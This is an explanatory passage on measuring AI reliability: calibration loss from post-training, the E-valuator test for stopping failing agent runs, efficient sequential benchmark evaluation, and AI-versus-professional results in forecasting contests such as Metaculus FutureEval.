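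Post-training can make these probabilities less accurate. Pretraining minimises log-loss, which favours honest probabilities, but reinforcement learning often gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, however confident the model is. Suppose that, given the evidence available to a model, the answer has a 60% chance of being A and a 40% chance of being B. Answering A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time gives an expected reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while always answering A gives 0.6. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, just as the improper penalty described earlier favours a forecaster who announces certainty. At a probability of 0.99 for A, the expected log-loss is 1.85 nats, compared with 0.67 for the honest forecast of 0.6.

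The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) shows this kind of damage. The base model's probabilities for multiple-choice answers were close to the observed frequencies, and post-training made them noticeably less accurate. Stated confidence can also be inaccurate. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested leading models on very difficult academic questions, and the models gave wrong answers with high confidence. But the exam kept only questions that earlier models had failed, so overconfidence was more likely than on a typical user's questions. Neither result applies directly to a current chatbot, because the effect depends on what the training rewards. A reward that includes a proper score for stated confidence would again favour honest statements of confidence.

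In deployment, the harder problem is usually finding out which answers were right. Tests can check code, and bank staff can check an answer about fees against the price list, but nobody may establish whether general financial advice was correct. If the bank scores only the answers that are easy to check, its labels are selective, as in the loan example. Staff could check a random sample of answers instead.

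### Stopping an agent that is going wrong

An agent, a language model that carries out a task in many steps, can fail long before anyone sees the final result. Developers therefore use verifiers, models that score each step. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) turns these scores into a test that can stop a run early. The null hypothesis is that the run will end in a correct result, so a false alarm means stopping a run that would have succeeded.

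Calibration alone does not limit false alarms. Suppose half of all runs would succeed if left to finish, and the developer stops any run whose calibrated chance of success falls to 20%. If the developer stops 40% of runs this way, 8% of all runs are stopped unnecessarily, which is 16% of those that would have succeeded.

E-valuator instead compares two explanations of the scores so far:

M = probability of these scores in failing runs / probability of these scores in successful runs.

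M is the capital of a challenger who bets that the run will fail. The developer estimates it by training a classifier on past runs with known results to predict success from the scores up to each step. If 60% of runs succeed overall and the classifier now gives this run a 20% chance of success, M is (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4) = 6. M reaches 20 when the classifier's probability of success falls to about 7%.

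If M were exact, stopping a run when M reaches 20 would limit false alarms to 5%, by Ville's inequality. Because M is an estimate, Sadhuka and colleagues set the threshold from a separate group of successful runs. They record the highest M in each run and choose a threshold that few of these values exceed. To be 95% sure that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, they need at least 59 successful runs.

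In tests on six datasets with three agents, E-valuator controlled false alarms better and caught more failing runs than the other methods, including thresholds on raw or recalibrated verifier scores. On one dataset, stopping early kept 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens.

The guarantee allows any dependence among the verifier's scores within a run, but it requires new successful runs to resemble the old ones. If users set harder tasks, successful runs may include more steps that look bad, and the false alarm rate may exceed 5%. E-valuator also evaluates each run separately, so to measure reliability over time, a developer could record the classifier's probability at a fixed step, such as the fifth, and compute its log-loss once the result is known.

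### A fixed set of questions

Developers can avoid waiting for outcomes by using questions with known answers. Large benchmarks contain thousands of questions, so Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, estimate a new model's average accuracy on a fixed set by asking only some of them. They compute a confidence sequence, so the tester can stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough.

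Their method uses earlier models' results to predict how likely the new model is to answer each question correctly. One version then estimates the average accuracy after each answer as

average prediction + (result − prediction for this question) / (N × q),

where the result is 1 or 0, N is the number of questions and q is the probability of choosing this question. Suppose the average prediction is 0.7, and the model fails a question that it had a predicted 90% chance of answering correctly. If every question was equally likely to be chosen, N × q is 1 and the estimate is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. A single estimate can be absurd, but the average over many answers approaches the true accuracy even if the predictions are poor.

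Choosing informative questions more often should speed this up, but it can also slow it down. If the tester had chosen the same question with a tenth of that probability, the correction would be −9 instead of −0.9. The bets behind the confidence sequence must be smaller to allow for such extremes, so the sequence narrows more slowly, as it also does when predictions are bad. In experiments on several synthetic datasets, choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes did better than the adaptive rules.

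Testing on a fixed set cannot detect a shift in use, however efficiently the tester samples the set. Suppose a model answers 95% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones correctly, and the set contains equal numbers of each. Its accuracy on the set is 70%. If the share of hard questions among users' requests rises from 50% to 90%, the model's accuracy for users falls from 70% to 50% but stays at 70% on the fixed set. An anytime-valid confidence sequence does not help, because it bounds only the average over those N questions.

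The fixed set is still useful for detecting changes in the model. If a supplier updates a chatbot without telling the bank, a lower score on the same questions is good evidence that the model has changed. If the score stays the same while live performance falls, the bank should first check whether the requests have changed.

### Forecasts of real events

Live forecasting contests come closest to Dawid's original loop. The organiser publishes a question about a future event, forecasters submit probabilities, and the organiser scores them once the outcome is known. The event has not happened yet, so the answer cannot be in a model's training data. This rules out the worst of the leakage that Paleka and colleagues found in tests on past events.

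The forecasting site Metaculus runs a contest called FutureEval for AI systems. In spring 2026, 173 bots made forecasts for 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the organisers hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

Metaculus uses logarithmic scores. For a question with listed outcomes, the head-to-head score of the bot team is

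100 × ln(bots' probability of the outcome / professionals' probability of it).

If the bots gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.8 and the professionals gave it 0.7, the bots score 13.4 points. The score is therefore −100 times the bots' excess log-loss relative to the professionals.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the latest season. The table shows the average score of the bot team against the professionals.

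| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is about 0.003 nats per question and is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The p-value implies a standard error of about 3 points, so either team could be several points better. If scores vary as much between questions as they did in spring, confirming a lead of 0.26 points would take around 20,000 questions. The professionals still did better as individuals. Four of the ten beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring.

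AI systems have also come close to the best human forecasters in other contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares them with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot called laertes was leading the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots, on 20 August 2026. The news agency AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places when the contest ended in September.

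These scores measure whole forecasting systems, in Dawid's sense, rather than language models alone. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring bot contest, ran several news searches in parallel, used more than one AI model and combined repeated forecasts. Metaculus also enters its own simpler bots, which all use the same prompt, to compare the underlying models. Only one of these, which used GPT-5.1, finished in the top 20. Scores also depend on how forecasts are combined. In summer, the team of the ten best bots scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

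Scores are easier to interpret when compared with those of a good reference forecaster. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters can see the current price in a prediction market, which is a probability. A bot could copy that price and score well without knowing anything about the event. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it.

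### When the questions change

Each season of a contest has new questions, so a change in score may come from the questions rather than the forecaster. In spring, the bot team scored −2.51 on yes/no questions and +3.47 on questions with a numerical answer. If the contest had included only these two types, in equal numbers, the same performance would have averaged +0.48, a narrow win for the bots. Metaculus warns that the samples for each type are small.

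The mix of question types alone cannot explain the large improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026, because the bots gained on every type. Their scores rose from −14.8 to −2.51 on yes/no questions, from −32.9 to −5.02 on multiple choice and from −23.2 to +3.47 on numerical questions. The questions within each type may still have become more favourable to bots, for example if more answers depended on routine data that a search can find.

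A bot's score can also change because the other forecasters change. Metaculus ranks individual bots by peer score, which compares each forecaster's log score with the average of the others'. A bot with an average loss of 0.40 nats scores 15 points if the others average 0.55, but only 5 if they improve to 0.45. Rankings depend even more on who takes part. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one bot finished 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup. It was also 37th of the 51 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, because the ranking favours those who answer more.

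The published score for a fixed set of forecasts can change. ForecastBench uses a reference value to convert its difficulty-adjusted scores into an index. *The copier line* found that the superforecasters' adjusted score had not changed since July 2024, but that their index fell by 4.7 points in four months because the reference value had risen by 36.9%.

Organisers could include an old, frozen bot in every season as a common reference. But its knowledge would become more outdated each year, so its loss would probably rise. A newer bot could then appear to improve without getting any better. A bot with access to current news would become outdated more slowly. Organisers could also publish the original probabilities and outcomes, so that anyone could recompute the scores against a reference of their choice.

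A contest record is good evidence of how well a forecasting system answers questions like those in the contest. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, and asks how this success declines on other kinds. One such kind is the conditional forecast, such as how an election win for one party would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If that party loses, nobody can score the forecast for its victory, so even a long record might contain few outcomes for the conditional questions users ask.
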